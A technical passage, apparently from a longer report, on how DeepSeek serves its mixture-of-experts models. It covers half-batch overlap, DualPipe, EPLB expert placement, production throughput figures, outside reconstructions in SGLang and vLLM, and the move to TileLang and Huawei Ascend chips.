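| Step | The GPU computes | The network carries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Attention for half A | Results for half B from the previous layer |
| 2 | Attention for half B | Half A's tokens to their experts |
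| 3 | Experts for half A | Half B's tokens to their experts |
| 4 | Experts for half B | Half A's results back |

Overlapping computation with communication reduces a layer's time from the sum of the two to, at best, the longer of the two. If a batch needed 600 microseconds of computation and 400 of communication per layer, perfect overlap would cut the total from 1,000 to 600 microseconds and raise throughput by two-thirds.

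Perfect overlap requires each exchange to take no longer than the computation that runs alongside it. In the notes to its profiling data, DeepSeek (2025) explains that it divides the attention work in prefill evenly between the two halves, even if that means splitting a single prompt. In decode, the steps differ more in length and attention takes a larger share of the time, so DeepSeek splits attention into two parts and runs the work as a five-stage pipeline.

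Kernels use the chip less efficiently when a batch is split, because each one works on half as many tokens. LMSYS measured the net effect of overlap in SGLang. In prefill, overlap raised throughput by 27% to 35% for the same number of tokens per GPU. It also reduced peak memory use enough to double the largest possible batch, which brought the total gain to 40.5%. In decode, throughput rose by 25.5% with 256 conversations per GPU but fell by 27% with 32. The break-even point was between 64 and 128 conversations per GPU.

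DeepSeek's average of about 88 conversations is in that uncertain range. But its conversations were more than twice as long as those in the test, and when attention takes longer, there is more time to hide communication. When the SGLang team artificially slowed attention and simulated checking two tokens per conversation at once, the gain from overlap was 35% with 128 conversations.

DeepSeek later divided the work more finely. *DeepSeek-V4* describes the Mega MoE kernel, which processes a layer's experts in waves. Each wave can start as soon as its tokens have arrived. In general inference, DeepSeek measured speeds 1.5 to 1.73 times those of strong non-fused baselines. It also calculated that, for V4-Pro, each gigabyte per second of bandwidth is enough to hide the communication for about 6.1 trillion operations per second, and that bandwidth beyond this ratio brings little benefit.

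### DualPipe, the training counterpart

DualPipe, released on the fourth day, applies the same idea to training and isn't used in serving. Training includes a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change. To train V3, DeepSeek divided the model's layers into 16 consecutive stages on different GPUs. Small batches travel forward through the stages and then back. GPUs wait for work at the start and end of this process, and engineers call this idle time a bubble.

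DualPipe feeds batches into both ends of the pipeline. It pairs the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, so that one can compute while the other communicates. Li, Deng and Liang, in *DualPipe*, compare the bubble with that of a standard schedule:

standard: (P − 1)(F + B)

DualPipe: (P/2 − 1)(FB + B − 3W)

P is the number of stages, F and B are the times for a forward and a backward pass, W is the part of B spent on the weights, and FB is the time for an overlapped forward and backward pass. If F is 1, B is 2, W is 1 and overlap saves no time, then FB is 3. With 16 stages, the bubble still shrinks from 45 units of time to 14, but each GPU has to store twice as many parameters.

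The published code contains the schedule, but users must write the overlapped forward and backward pass for their own model. The third developer is Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder.

### Three load balancers

One overloaded chip in a decode group can leave 143 others waiting. DeepSeek uses three balancers to prevent this.

| Balancer | What it evens out among GPUs | Code released in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
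| Prefill | Attention computation and number of input tokens | None |
| Decode | KV cache in use and number of requests | None |
| Expert | Tokens arriving for the experts | EPLB |

The prefill balancer has two goals because equal numbers of tokens don't mean equal work. In ordinary attention, computation grows with the square of a text's length. A prompt of 16,000 tokens and sixteen prompts of 1,000 tokens send the same number of tokens to the experts, but the long prompt needs about sixteen times as much attention computation as the short ones combined. Decoding has a similar problem, since the work for each new token grows with the amount of cached text. DeepSeek states the goals of both balancers but doesn't explain how they meet them.

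### EPLB and a worked example

EPLB determines which experts to duplicate and where to put the copies. Zhang (2025), in *Code Review*, describes it as a single Python file of about 160 lines containing a simple heuristic. If expert i receives w_i tokens and has c_i copies, each copy handles about w_i / c_i of them. The aim is to minimize the total number of tokens on the busiest GPU.

The programmer CalvinXKY, in *EPLB visualization*, reproduces DeepSeek's own example. One layer has 12 experts, numbered 0 to 11, and eight GPUs in two machines, with room for two experts on each GPU. The experts' loads range from 4 to 183 and add up to 1,033, or 129 per GPU if the division were perfect. Without copies, the GPU holding expert 10 would have a load of at least 183. EPLB uses the four spare places to duplicate experts 1, 4, 5 and 10, the busiest four:

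| Machine | GPU | Experts | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | half of 5, all of 6 | 82.5 + 39 = 121.5 |
| 1 | 2 | half of 5, all of 7 | 82.5 + 4 = 86.5 |
| 1 | 3 | half of 4, all of 8 | 52 + 73 = 125 |
| 1 | 4 | half of 4, all of 3 | 52 + 61 = 113 |
| 2 | 5 | half of 10, all of 9 | 91.5 + 56 = 147.5 |
| 2 | 6 | half of 10, all of 2 | 91.5 + 40 = 131.5 |
| 2 | 7 | half of 1, all of 0 | 66 + 90 = 156 |
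| 2 | 8 | half of 1, all of 11 | 66 + 86 = 152 |

The highest load falls by 15%, from 183 to 156. It could fall to 139 if EPLB were able to place any expert on any GPU. But the experts in this example form four groups of three, and EPLB keeps each group within one machine to reduce traffic between machines. As a result, the second machine receives 587 of the 1,033 tokens.

EPLB uses this grouped policy when the number of machines divides the number of expert groups. V3 has eight groups, so the policy works for prefill on four machines. For decode on 18 machines, EPLB ignores the groups and balances the load across all the GPUs.

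In SGLang, EPLB raised throughput by a factor of 1.49 in prefill and 2.54 in decode, according to LMSYS. The test conditions were favorable because the team arranged the experts using data similar to the test data. EPLB needs a forecast of each expert's load, which can shift as real customers change what they ask about. DeepSeek left its forecasting method out of the release and suggested using a moving average of past loads. It had written in December 2024 that it adjusted the set of duplicated experts about every ten minutes.

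A placement based on averages can't correct for differences between batches. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) addresses this with Waterfill, which sends the shared expert's work to less busy GPUs. Waterfill increased total throughput by 1.5% to 4.7% on two machines running models like V3 and R1, a small gain compared with EPLB's.

### What each machine delivered

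DeepSeek's figures cover 24 hours from 27 to 28 February 2025 and include requests from its website, app and API.

| | Input (prefill) | Output (decode) |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in 24 hours | 608 billion | 168 billion |
| Tokens per second, per eight-GPU machine | 73,700 | 14,800 |
| Average number of machines this implies | 95.5 | 131.4 |

The last row is derived from the other two. It adds up to 226.9 machines, almost exactly the average of 226.75 that DeepSeek reported, so the figures are consistent with each other, though not necessarily correct. They show that decode occupied nearly three-fifths of the hardware.

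The input figure overstates how much each prefill machine computed, because the system found the KV cache for 342 billion input tokens, or 56.3%, already stored on disk. Each machine processed only about 32,200 new tokens a second. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed about 218 prefill machines without the stored cache, so reusing it saved more than 120 machines, over half the size of the whole service.

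Loading stored caches can also slow the rest of the system. Zhao and colleagues report that moving cache data from a machine's main memory to its GPUs can use all the bandwidth of the internal connection between them. Traffic between experts uses the same connection, so the two can compete and cause sudden delays.

Users received an average of 20 to 22 tokens a second, and the cache held an average of 4,989 tokens for each token the model generated. Each GPU produced 1,850 tokens a second, which, divided by the speed per user, gives the 88 or so conversations mentioned earlier. The theoretical limit for this kind of network was 67 tokens a second per user, with far fewer tokens on each GPU, so DeepSeek evidently chose a lower cost per token over faster answers.

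Production was slower than DeepSeek's own profiling runs. LMSYS calculated from the profiling data that a machine could process about 62,700 new input tokens a second, nearly twice the production rate. It could generate 18,600 output tokens a second, about a quarter more than in production. The profiling runs used full batches and simulated a perfectly even distribution of tokens among the experts. Uneven demand probably accounts for much of the difference.

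Newer chips have since reached much higher speeds. Engineers from Meta and Nvidia, writing for vLLM, reported 10,100 output tokens a second per GPU for models of this type on Nvidia's GB200, though with a different mix of requests.

#### Machines that changed jobs at night

DeepSeek used all its available machines for serving during the day, then moved some of them to research and training when demand fell at night. Serving used 278 machines, or 2,224 GPUs, at its peak that day and about 227 machines on average. Keeping all 278 in service all day would have taken another 9,840 GPU-hours.

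This arrangement suits a company that trains its own models, because it can run research at night on machines that inference doesn't need. A company that only sells inference has to find another use for those machines or pay for them while they sit idle.

### What outsiders could rebuild

By May 2025 the SGLang team had built a similar system on 12 machines with eight H100s each. The team used DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB and followed DeepSeek's description of the half-batches, but wrote its own scheduling code and its own method for moving caches from prefill to decode. LMSYS reported a prefill speed of 50,300 tokens a second per machine, 20% below DeepSeek's profiling run. The gap shrank to about 6% when the team simulated a perfect balance among experts.

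In decode, the team came within 6.6% of DeepSeek's profiling run while using about half as many machines. That result also depended on simulating the effect of DeepSeek's method of predicting several tokens at a time, which SGLang couldn't yet fully combine with the rest of the design. The team assumed that 70% of the predictions would be right.

A third result, 22,300 output tokens a second per machine, is well above DeepSeek's production figure of 14,800. But it came from shorter texts and 256 conversations per GPU. That works out to about 11 tokens a second for each user, half of what DeepSeek's customers received.

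A capable team with nearly a hundred GPUs could therefore reproduce the basic design within about two months. The description was much less help with running a service for the public. It doesn't explain the methods the prefill and decode balancers use, how DeepSeek manages the cache on disk, or how it moves machines between serving and research. Outsiders also lacked data on DeepSeek's traffic. The SGLang team didn't know how often requests from DeepSeek's customers used each expert, so it could test EPLB only on substitute data.

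## April 2025: the engine stays private and others build their own

In April 2025, a few weeks after Open-Source Week, DeepSeek published a page titled "The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine". The engine was the largest piece missing from the February releases. DeepSeek announced that it would contribute the engine to the open-source community, but explained why it would not publish the whole codebase.

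### Three obstacles

The engine began as a fork of vLLM, a copy of the code that DeepSeek's engineers then developed separately. They had made the copy more than a year earlier, at least eight months before V3 came out, and had since changed it heavily to suit DeepSeek's models. vLLM had changed too, and after that long, an improvement to one version rarely fits the other without rewriting. DeepSeek also said its version would be hard to extend to other uses.

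The engine also depended on DeepSeek's internal infrastructure, including its cluster management tools. DeepSeek moved machines between serving and research every night, so the engine probably had to work closely with the software that assigns machines to jobs. Outsiders don't have that software, and DeepSeek considered the engine impractical for them without significant changes.

The last obstacle was a shortage of people. Maintainers of a public engine have to respond to bug reports and requests to support other models and chips. DeepSeek described itself as a small research team focused on better models, without the capacity to maintain a large open-source project.

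An old fork and a small team are good reasons not to run a general-purpose project but weaker reasons to keep the code private, since a company can publish code once, as is, without promising support. Other engineers could have studied DeepSeek's scheduler even if the engine ran only V3. The engine's dependence on internal tools is harder to work around, and Riley reports that DeepSeek gave the same reason in October 2026 for withholding its cache management and load balancing.

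### The offer, and the headlines

Instead of releasing the engine, DeepSeek promised to turn its reusable features into independent libraries and to share its optimizations with existing open-source projects. It also promised to coordinate with those projects and with chipmakers before each future model launch, so that outsiders could serve the new model at state-of-the-art speed from the first day.

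DeepSeek released no engine in April 2025 (DeepInfer followed eighteen months later), but some reports announced that it had. In *DeepSeek Open-Sources Custom Inference Engine Built on vLLM*, written for AiNews.com with help from ChatGPT, Shapiro first states that DeepSeek "has open-sourced its proprietary inference engine", then lists DeepSeek's reasons for not doing so. DeepSeek's own title and opening lines make the mistake easy to understand.

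### What the SGLang team had to write itself

On 5 May 2025, the SGLang team presented its reconstruction of DeepSeek's serving system, the best early test of whether the published parts could make up for the unreleased engine. The table gives LMSYS's account of how the work was split.

| Task | DeepSeek supplied | The SGLang team wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange between chips | DeepEP | Code to select the right kernels for each phase |
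| Expert calculations | DeepGEMM | A kernel that groups incoming tokens by expert in prefill |
| Placement of experts | EPLB | A way to move experts while the service runs |
| Overlapping two half-batches | A description | The scheduling code |
| Separating prefill from decode | A description | Pairing of servers and transfer of the cache |

SGLang separates the phases by pairing a prefill server with a decode server for each request. The decode server first reserves memory for the KV cache. The prefill server then computes the cache and sends it over in the background, so both servers can continue their other work.

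Scheduling the half-batches was harder than DeepSeek's outline suggests. If the engine starts a prefill exchange before giving the GPU any calculations, the GPU sits idle while the CPU waits for DeepEP's token count, and the overlap has little benefit. The team therefore had the engine submit the calculations first.

EPLB only calculates where the experts should go. To move them, SGLang loads their weights from disk into main memory ahead of time, copies them to the GPU in the background, and then puts them in place with a quick copy within GPU memory.

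### How close the reconstruction came

LMSYS reported throughput of 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens a second per machine with 2,000-token inputs. SGLang's older method, which used tensor parallelism over 16 GPUs, was up to 3.3 times slower in prefill and 5.2 times slower in decode. The team attributed the decode gain largely to batches four times as large, which fit because each GPU held fewer expert weights.

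Both headline figures exceed DeepSeek's own production averages, by 62% for newly computed input and by 51% for output. But the SGLang team tested prefill and decode separately, each time assuming that the other phase had unlimited capacity. It used four machines for the detailed prefill tests and nine for decode, but its cluster had only 12, so those results can't come from a single running service.

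The decode workloads also differed:

| | DeepSeek, production | DeepSeek, profiling run | SGLang, headline test | SGLang, closest match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 18 | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Conversations per GPU | about 88 | 128 | 256 | 128 |
| Cached tokens per conversation | 4,989 | 4,096 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Cached tokens per GPU | 439,000 | 524,000 | 512,000 | 512,000 |
| Output tokens per second, per machine | 14,800 | 18,598 | 22,282 | 17,373 |

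The fourth row, which follows from the two above it, explains much of the headline result. Each GPU held about half a million cached tokens in both SGLang tests and in DeepSeek's profiling run. In the headline test those tokens belonged to twice as many conversations, so each GPU served twice as many users while reading the same amount of cache.

The last column is the fairer comparison, though it includes the simulated effect of predicting several tokens at a time. It is equivalent to about 17 tokens a second for each user, compared with the 20 to 22 that DeepSeek's customers received. Users of the SGLang system would also have waited two to five seconds for the first token, and LMSYS said the system needed more work for real-time use.

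SGLang's H100s have more than twice the NVLink bandwidth of DeepSeek's H800s, which should help mostly in prefill, because DeepEP's decode kernels mainly use the network between machines. DeepSeek spread its experts over more GPUs during decode. SGLang used 72, so each GPU held four routed experts per layer instead of DeepSeek's two, and LMSYS suggests that this may be why SGLang's expert kernels ran 25% slower. Dispatch through DeepEP took about 0.17 milliseconds per layer in both systems, so SGLang got about the same dispatch speed from the published library as DeepSeek did.

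LMSYS calculated a cost of $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's API price. That figure corresponds to $2 per GPU-hour and covers only the decode machines. At the same GPU price, the headline input speed gives about 8.5 cents per million input tokens, so prefill would cost more than decode for a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. The estimate also assumes the machines are always full, which few services achieve.

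### The libraries enter the public engines

vLLM's developers had started on the same work. Goin, Shaw and colleagues, in *How we optimized vLLM for DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reviewed DeepSeek's releases that March and set out a plan for integrating them. According to an answer on the project's forum, *Will vLLM follow-up DeepSeek's inference system*, the priorities for the second quarter of 2025 included expert parallelism with DeepEP and the separation of prefill from decode.

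Public engines could soon compete with private ones on latency too. The vLLM project reports that the cloud company DigitalOcean used vLLM to serve DeepSeek-V3.2 at 230 tokens a second per user, more than four times the speed most providers offered for that model. DigitalOcean ran it on newer Nvidia chips, and the figure measures the speed of a single answer, so it is weak evidence about cost.

The launch of V4 in late April 2026 tested DeepSeek's promise to coordinate with outside projects. vLLM and SGLang both supported the model on release day. LMSYS's *DeepSeek-V4 on Day 0* (2026) thanks DeepSeek for its "Day-0 collaboration", and the vLLM team thanks DeepSeek's leadership for its trust and support. Both projects had rebuilt their cache management for V4's new attention design, so they almost certainly received details in advance.

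SGLang used FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM's Mega MoE kernel. vLLM also used FlashMLA and planned to add Mega MoE. But DeepSeek's libraries don't manage the cache, and V4 made this much harder because its layers compress the cache at different rates. The engine also has to keep unfinished groups of tokens until it merges them.

vLLM's solution was to reserve memory for 256 tokens at a time in every compressed layer. Such a block holds 64 entries in a layer that merges four tokens and two entries in a layer that merges 128. vLLM then chose the sizes so that all the kinds of cached data fit into just three sizes of memory page, which prevents small unusable gaps from building up. It treats the unfinished groups like a short window of recent text, so existing code can store them and send them between machines.

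SGLang wrote a different cache manager for the same purpose. The manager also moves entries that the model isn't using to the CPU's memory, which raised throughput on long texts by up to three times. In a test with a single conversation on B200 chips, V4-Pro produced 199 tokens a second with 4,000 tokens of context and 180 with 900,000.

The libraries still reflected some of DeepSeek's own choices. On Blackwell chips, FlashMLA accepts attention heads only in multiples of 128. This suits an operator who keeps all of a layer's heads on one GPU, as DeepSeek did when serving V3 in 2025. SGLang also lets users divide the heads among GPUs, so it pads each GPU's share with dummy heads and discards their results. LMSYS says the extra arithmetic barely slows decoding, since decoding speed is limited mainly by memory access.

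### DeepSeek V4 from release day onward

SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, measures public engines in a continuing benchmark called InferenceX. It runs published versions with published settings, including those that perform badly, and repeats the tests as the software changes. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports the results for V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters.

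On Nvidia chips, vLLM and SGLang worked on release day with few problems. vLLM could also run prefill and decode separately on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, with up to five times the throughput per GPU of a B200 setup. A year earlier, the SGLang team had needed about two months to build such a system for V3.

Nvidia's own engine, TensorRT-LLM, failed in a more troubling way. One of its kernels was written for internal vectors of 4,096 numbers, but V4-Pro's have 7,168. At first a check stopped the program with an error message. Nvidia's engineers removed the check without adding support for the larger size, and for more than a week V4-Pro produced invalid text on the engine's default settings. SemiAnalysis found the cause and wrote the fix.

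At first, SGLang generated only one or two tokens per second per user on AMD's MI355X chip. SGLang lacked working AMD versions of several kernels, including the attention kernel that FlashMLA provides on Nvidia hardware, and used slow general-purpose code instead. AMD's engineers replaced that code step by step. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports that this increased throughput per GPU by a factor of 110.5 in 26 days. DeepSeek's libraries had spared engine developers this work on Nvidia chips.

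Performance on Nvidia chips also rose considerably after release day:

| Chip and engine | Period | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|
| B300, SGLang | Less than a week | 3× |
| B200, vLLM, at 50 tokens a second per user | Release day to 5 June | About 1.7× |
| GB300, SGLang, at about 50 tokens a second per user | April to June | 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per GPU, about 5× |

Shan and colleagues credit the B300 gain to DeepSeek's Mega MoE kernel and to spreading the experts over four GPUs instead of eight. On the B200, they report a rise from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt of electricity. At their estimate of 2.17 kilowatts per GPU, including the data center's overhead, that is a rise from about 650 to nearly 1,100 tokens a second per GPU. The hardware was the same throughout, so the whole gain came from software.

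The GB300 figure needs correcting. It comes from PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek V4 on GB300 with SGLang*, which compares a first version without speculative decoding (drafting several tokens with little compute and having the main model check them together) with a later version that uses it. Like-for-like comparisons show smaller gains, with 2.1 times the throughput at 40 tokens a second per user without speculative decoding, and 2.6 times at 80 tokens a second with it.

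Much of this improvement came from changes to the engine. SGLang had been reserving too much memory for the window of recent tokens, and calculating the amount more accurately allowed larger batches. The developers also adjusted the ratio of prefill to decode machines and the number of GPUs sharing the experts. In one run, correcting one line of faulty arithmetic raised the share of drafted tokens that the model accepted from 57% to 70%. DeepSeek must have solved similar problems in its private engine, but outsiders had to work out the solutions themselves.

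By 6 June, Shan and colleagues estimated the cost on GB300 at 15.6 cents per million output tokens, with each user receiving 50 tokens a second. In 2025, the SGLang team had estimated 20 cents for a smaller model at about 11 tokens a second. Newer chips account for some of the improvement, and the two teams counted costs differently.

#### Longer conversations

These tests used inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000, starting with an empty cache. Coding agents produce very different traffic. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a benchmark that replays 393 recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For V4, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and only 413 output tokens. Most of the input repeats earlier parts of the session and can come from the cache.

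Memory capacity then becomes decisive. With 384 sessions running at once, a B300 system had 91% of its input already cached in GPU memory. A B200 system, which had room for only half as many cached tokens, had just 73% cached there even with 196 sessions, and fetched nearly 20% from slower main memory.

SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports that vLLM reached 71,955 tokens a second per GPU on this benchmark, at 50 tokens a second per user, in tests that ran until 29 September 2026. That figure counts all tokens, including input the engine found in its cache, so it is not directly comparable with the GB300 figure of 11,200. If half a percent of the tokens were output, as in the median request, each GPU would be generating about 360 tokens a second. The total also drops sharply when each user is served faster, to 11,247 for the best engine at 75 tokens a second per user.

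Guided by the benchmark, outside developers worked on the layers that DeepSeek had kept private. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes that developers made to open-source projects using AgentX as a guide. Besides the engines, these projects include LMCache and Mooncake, which store KV cache outside the GPU, and Nvidia's Dynamo, which can send a conversation back to the machine that holds its cache. In September, vLLM (2026) reported up to 130,000 tokens a second per GPU for V4-Pro on AgentX, after work on cache management and on separating prefill from decode.

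Maintaining an engine had become a business. The vLLM team founded Inferact and the SGLang team founded RadixArk, and Shan and colleagues report that each company has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Relying on existing projects gave DeepSeek far more maintenance than its small team could have provided.

SemiAnalysis couldn't test DeepSeek's own engine while it was private, so the InferenceX results don't compare it with the public engines. They do show that on release day the public engines performed well below what the chips could do, and a later result suggests that a gap remained. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (November 2026) reported three times vLLM's peak throughput for V4.1-Flash on the same B200 chips. Peak throughput is only one point on the curve, and at more than a hundred simultaneous sessions doubleAI reported twice the speed per user. The company was promoting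 its own optimization system, Maxwell.

The public engines were still the practical choice for most operators. A day after DeepSeek released DeepInfer, an overview on the Korean PyTorch community's forum recommended vLLM or SGLang, which already supported V4.1-Flash, for teams that needed to offer the model through an API (*DeepInfer*, 2026).

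## TileLang kernels and support for Huawei's Ascend chips

DeepSeek wrote its February 2025 libraries for Nvidia's chips, and other chipmakers then ported some of them. Over the next eighteen months, DeepSeek moved much of its kernel work to TileLang, a programming language that works with chips from several manufacturers. On 30 September 2026, it released its own versions of the main libraries for Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepInfer, published three weeks later, supports both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

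### What ties a developer to Nvidia

CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, combines a language, a compiler that produces code only for Nvidia chips, and a large collection of ready-made libraries. DeepSeek's early releases depended on it at several levels. DeepGEMM's method of adding up 8-bit products every 128 steps solved a problem in Nvidia's Hopper generation of GPUs. DeepEP ran first on NVSHMEM and then on NCCL, both Nvidia communication libraries. Engineers' habits also add to the dependence on CUDA. IEEE ComSoc reports that a Chinese technology executive considers the ecosystem around CUDA, not the chips, to be Nvidia's biggest advantage.

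A second platform therefore needs more than a fast chip. *国产 AI 芯片软件生态白皮书*, a white paper on software for Chinese AI chips, lists a stable base, a rich set of fast kernels, a good compiler, compatibility with frameworks such as PyTorch, and an active developer community. It describes two approaches. The chipmaker Moore Threads imitates CUDA closely so that existing programs need few changes. Huawei built its own stack, CANN, in which programmers write kernels in the Ascend C language. According to Huawei's *Ascend* (2025), the company set up a technical steering committee for CANN and promised to develop Ascend software as open source.

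Huawei's approach requires developers to rewrite more, including replacing NCCL with Huawei's HCCL. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 points out in *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！* that the two differ in interface, performance and how they handle failures, and that a small mismatch can ruin a training run without any error message.

Ascend kernels are also hard to write. In *AscendKernelGen* (2026), a language model without special training produced no complex Ascend kernels that compiled. After training on Ascend code, it produced a kernel that compiled within ten attempts for 95.5% of the tasks, and 64% worked correctly. Language models learn from published code, so the initial failure suggests that little Ascend code had been published.

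Huawei's Triton-Ascend lets programs written in Triton, OpenAI's kernel language, run on Ascend chips. According to its guide, a programmer needs to change only the device name and a few CUDA-specific calls. The guide's example adds two vectors, which is much simpler than computing attention.

### Multiplying matrices in tiles

A team at Peking University originally developed TileLang on top of TVM, an open-source compiler framework. Programmers use a form of Python to describe operations on tiles, which are rectangular blocks of a matrix. The compiler determines what each of the chip's threads has to do.

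Suppose a kernel multiplies two matrices, A and B, each with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns of 16-bit numbers. Each of the 16.8 million numbers in the result depends on one row of A and one column of B. A chip that fetched that row and column from main memory for each number would read 275 gigabytes in total.

The kernel instead divides the result into 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128. All 16,384 numbers in a tile depend on the same 128 rows and 128 columns, so the chip can fetch these once per tile and reuse them. It then reads only 2.1 gigabytes. For a tile with sides of length t and matrices of width K, at two bytes per number,

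operations per byte read = (2 · t² · K) / (2 · t · K · 2) = t / 2

With t = 128, the chip does 64 operations per byte, compared with half an operation per byte without tiles. Caches raise this further because neighboring tiles share rows or columns.

The rows and columns for one tile still take up two megabytes, too much for the small, fast memory next to the arithmetic units. The kernel therefore works through them in pieces 32 numbers wide. In simplified TileLang, the main loop looks like this:

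```
for k in T.Pipelined(128, num_stages=3):
    T.copy(next piece of A, A_shared)
    T.copy(next piece of B, B_shared)
    T.gemm(A_shared, B_shared, total)
```

The two copy commands load a piece of each matrix into shared memory. T.gemm multiplies the pieces and adds the product to a running total in the registers, the smallest and fastest memory on the chip. After 128 rounds the tile is complete, and the kernel writes it to main memory. With num_stages=3, the compiler overlaps the rounds, so the chip fetches new pieces while it multiplies earlier ones.

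In CUDA, the programmer writes instructions for individual threads, specifying which numbers each thread fetches, how to arrange them in shared memory to avoid conflicts between threads, when threads must wait for one another, and which matrix instructions to use. According to 雷峰网, a fast CUDA version takes more than 500 lines, compared with just over 30 in TileLang.

### What the compiler can and can't do

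*TileLang* (2025) describes a compiler with five stages. The early stages turn the Python program into TVM's internal format, and the later ones produce code for a particular chip. To support a new chip, developers add a backend that translates commands such as T.gemm into the chip's own instructions. By September 2026 TileLang officially supported chips from Nvidia, AMD and Apple as well as the Ascend 950. Separate projects supported chips from MetaX, Moore Threads and Hygon.

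Code written in simpler languages usually runs somewhat slower, because the compiler makes decisions that an expert would make better. Triton leaves much of the memory management to its compiler, while TileLang lets the programmer decide where to store data, how to divide the work among threads and how many loop iterations to overlap. In the H100 benchmarks that 雷峰网 cites, TileLang was faster than Triton and about as fast as cuBLAS, Nvidia's matrix library.

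The best tile size depends on how much fast memory a chip has, so programmers may have to tune the same TileLang kernel again for each chip model. They also can't use a new instruction until someone adds it to TileLang's backend, and they can't make some optimizations in TileLang at all, such as the single-bit change DeepSeek made to DeepGEMM's compiled code in 2025. DeepSeek has continued to maintain DeepGEMM and FlashMLA as specialized libraries, which suggests it still finds hand-tuning worthwhile for the most demanding calculations.

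### From V3.2-Exp to TileKernels

DeepSeek used TileLang publicly in September 2025, when it released V3.2-Exp, the experimental model that introduced sparse attention. It published the new kernels both as TileLang versions that researchers could easily read and change and as faster CUDA versions in DeepGEMM and FlashMLA. One of the operations selects the highest-scoring tokens for attention. 雷峰网 reports that a TileLang kernel does this 2 to 20 times as fast as PyTorch's standard function, although that function isn't designed for sparse attention.

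TileLang soon became a production tool. DeepSeek says that most of the kernels used to train the V4 models are written in it (杨, 2026, *DeepSeek 开源华为昇腾基础组件*). BestHub reported the TileKernels library alongside the new DeepEP shortly before V4's release in April 2026. The library handles routine vector calculations and moves data in memory. A model needs many such kernels, and a new design often requires new ones, so writing them quickly can matter more than gaining the last few percent of speed.

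### The Ascend toolkit of September 2026

DeepSeek's models ran on Ascend chips before the company released any Ascend code of its own. When V3.2-Exp came out, Huawei's engineers and the developers of vLLM's Ascend version adapted it for the chips, and Tom's Hardware reports that the CANN team published instructions for running it. *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026) describes the later V4 in its headline as having "full support" from Huawei's chips.

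The 30 September 2026 release contains Ascend versions of TileLang, DeepGEMM, DeepEP, FlashMLA, TileKernels and DeepSelect, a library that selects items from larger sets of data. DeepSeek says each one matches a component it had already published for Nvidia chips.

The announcement presented TileLang as the foundation. On Ascend, TileLang translates tile programs into Ascend C. 龙 reports in *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限* that DeepSeek argued an independent software ecosystem must begin with a language that is general, easy to use and able to reach the hardware's limits.

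DeepSeek claimed that every TileLang kernel it uses in training has a fast counterpart on Ascend. 雷峰网 went further when it introduced the toolkit, promising that one set of code could run on every chip. But a counterpart may be a separate program. For example, *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) links to separate Ascend repositories for DeepGEMM and DeepEP.

Hardware differences are a good reason for separate versions. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel of SemiAnalysis tested has 28 "cube" cores for matrix multiplication and two "vector" cores for each cube core, whereas Nvidia puts both kinds of arithmetic unit inside every streaming multiprocessor. Attention alternates between matrix multiplication and other operations, such as exponentials, so an Ascend kernel has to coordinate work between different cores. Huawei also makes the 950PR and 950DT in several variants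 with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, because only some of the chips it produces meet the full specification.

#### How close to the limit

In September DeepSeek said only that the components came close to the hardware's limit in several key tests. More precise figures followed an update in late November. *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元* (赵, 2026) reports that FlashMLA used 98.5% of the Ascend 950's arithmetic capacity in prefill and 86.1% in decode. DeepEP reached 90% to 95% of the maximum bandwidth when connecting 8 to 32 chips. Those groups are smaller than the 128-chip machine, or supernode, that DeepSeek and Huawei developed together.

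赵 also gives FlashMLA's speeds for sparse attention on both brands:

| Phase | Ascend 950 | Nvidia B200 | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 425 TFLOPS | 1,350 TFLOPS | 31% |
| Decode | 372 TFLOPS | 1,024 TFLOPS | 36% |

Dividing each Ascend speed by its utilization gives the same peak, about 432 TFLOPS, so the two sets of figures are consistent. They also show that the software has little room left to improve. Even a prefill kernel that reached this peak would run at only 32% of the B200's measured speed.

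### What DeepInfer supports

When DeepSeek published DeepInfer on 20 October, it listed support for Nvidia's SM100 Blackwell GPUs, which include the B200, and Huawei's Ascend 950. It did not list Hopper, the generation for which it had written its 2025 libraries. A company with H100s or H800s can still use many of the kernels but needs a different engine.

Ascend support was incomplete at first. Riley reports that two features for keeping outputs identical from run to run worked only on Nvidia chips, and that DeepSeek had run all its published benchmarks on Nvidia chips. Ascend owners could install the engine but had no figures for how well it would perform.

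On 1 December DeepSeek released the Ascend code it uses in production. The new version has optimized kernels, communication, memory management and scheduling. 赵 adds that it includes deterministic sampling, which makes the engine choose the same token whenever the model produces the same probabilities. This makes output more repeatable, but the probabilities can still vary slightly if the kernels add numbers in a different order.

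DeepSeek also published its first production figures for Ascend, covering two hours of V4.1-Flash traffic on a 950DT supernode. HardverFokusz.hu's *Nyílt forráskódú lett a DeepSeek DeepInfer kódja* (2026) gives them next to those of a rival product that DeepSeek didn't name:

| | Ascend 950DT | Unnamed rival | Ascend compared with rival |
|---|---|---|---|
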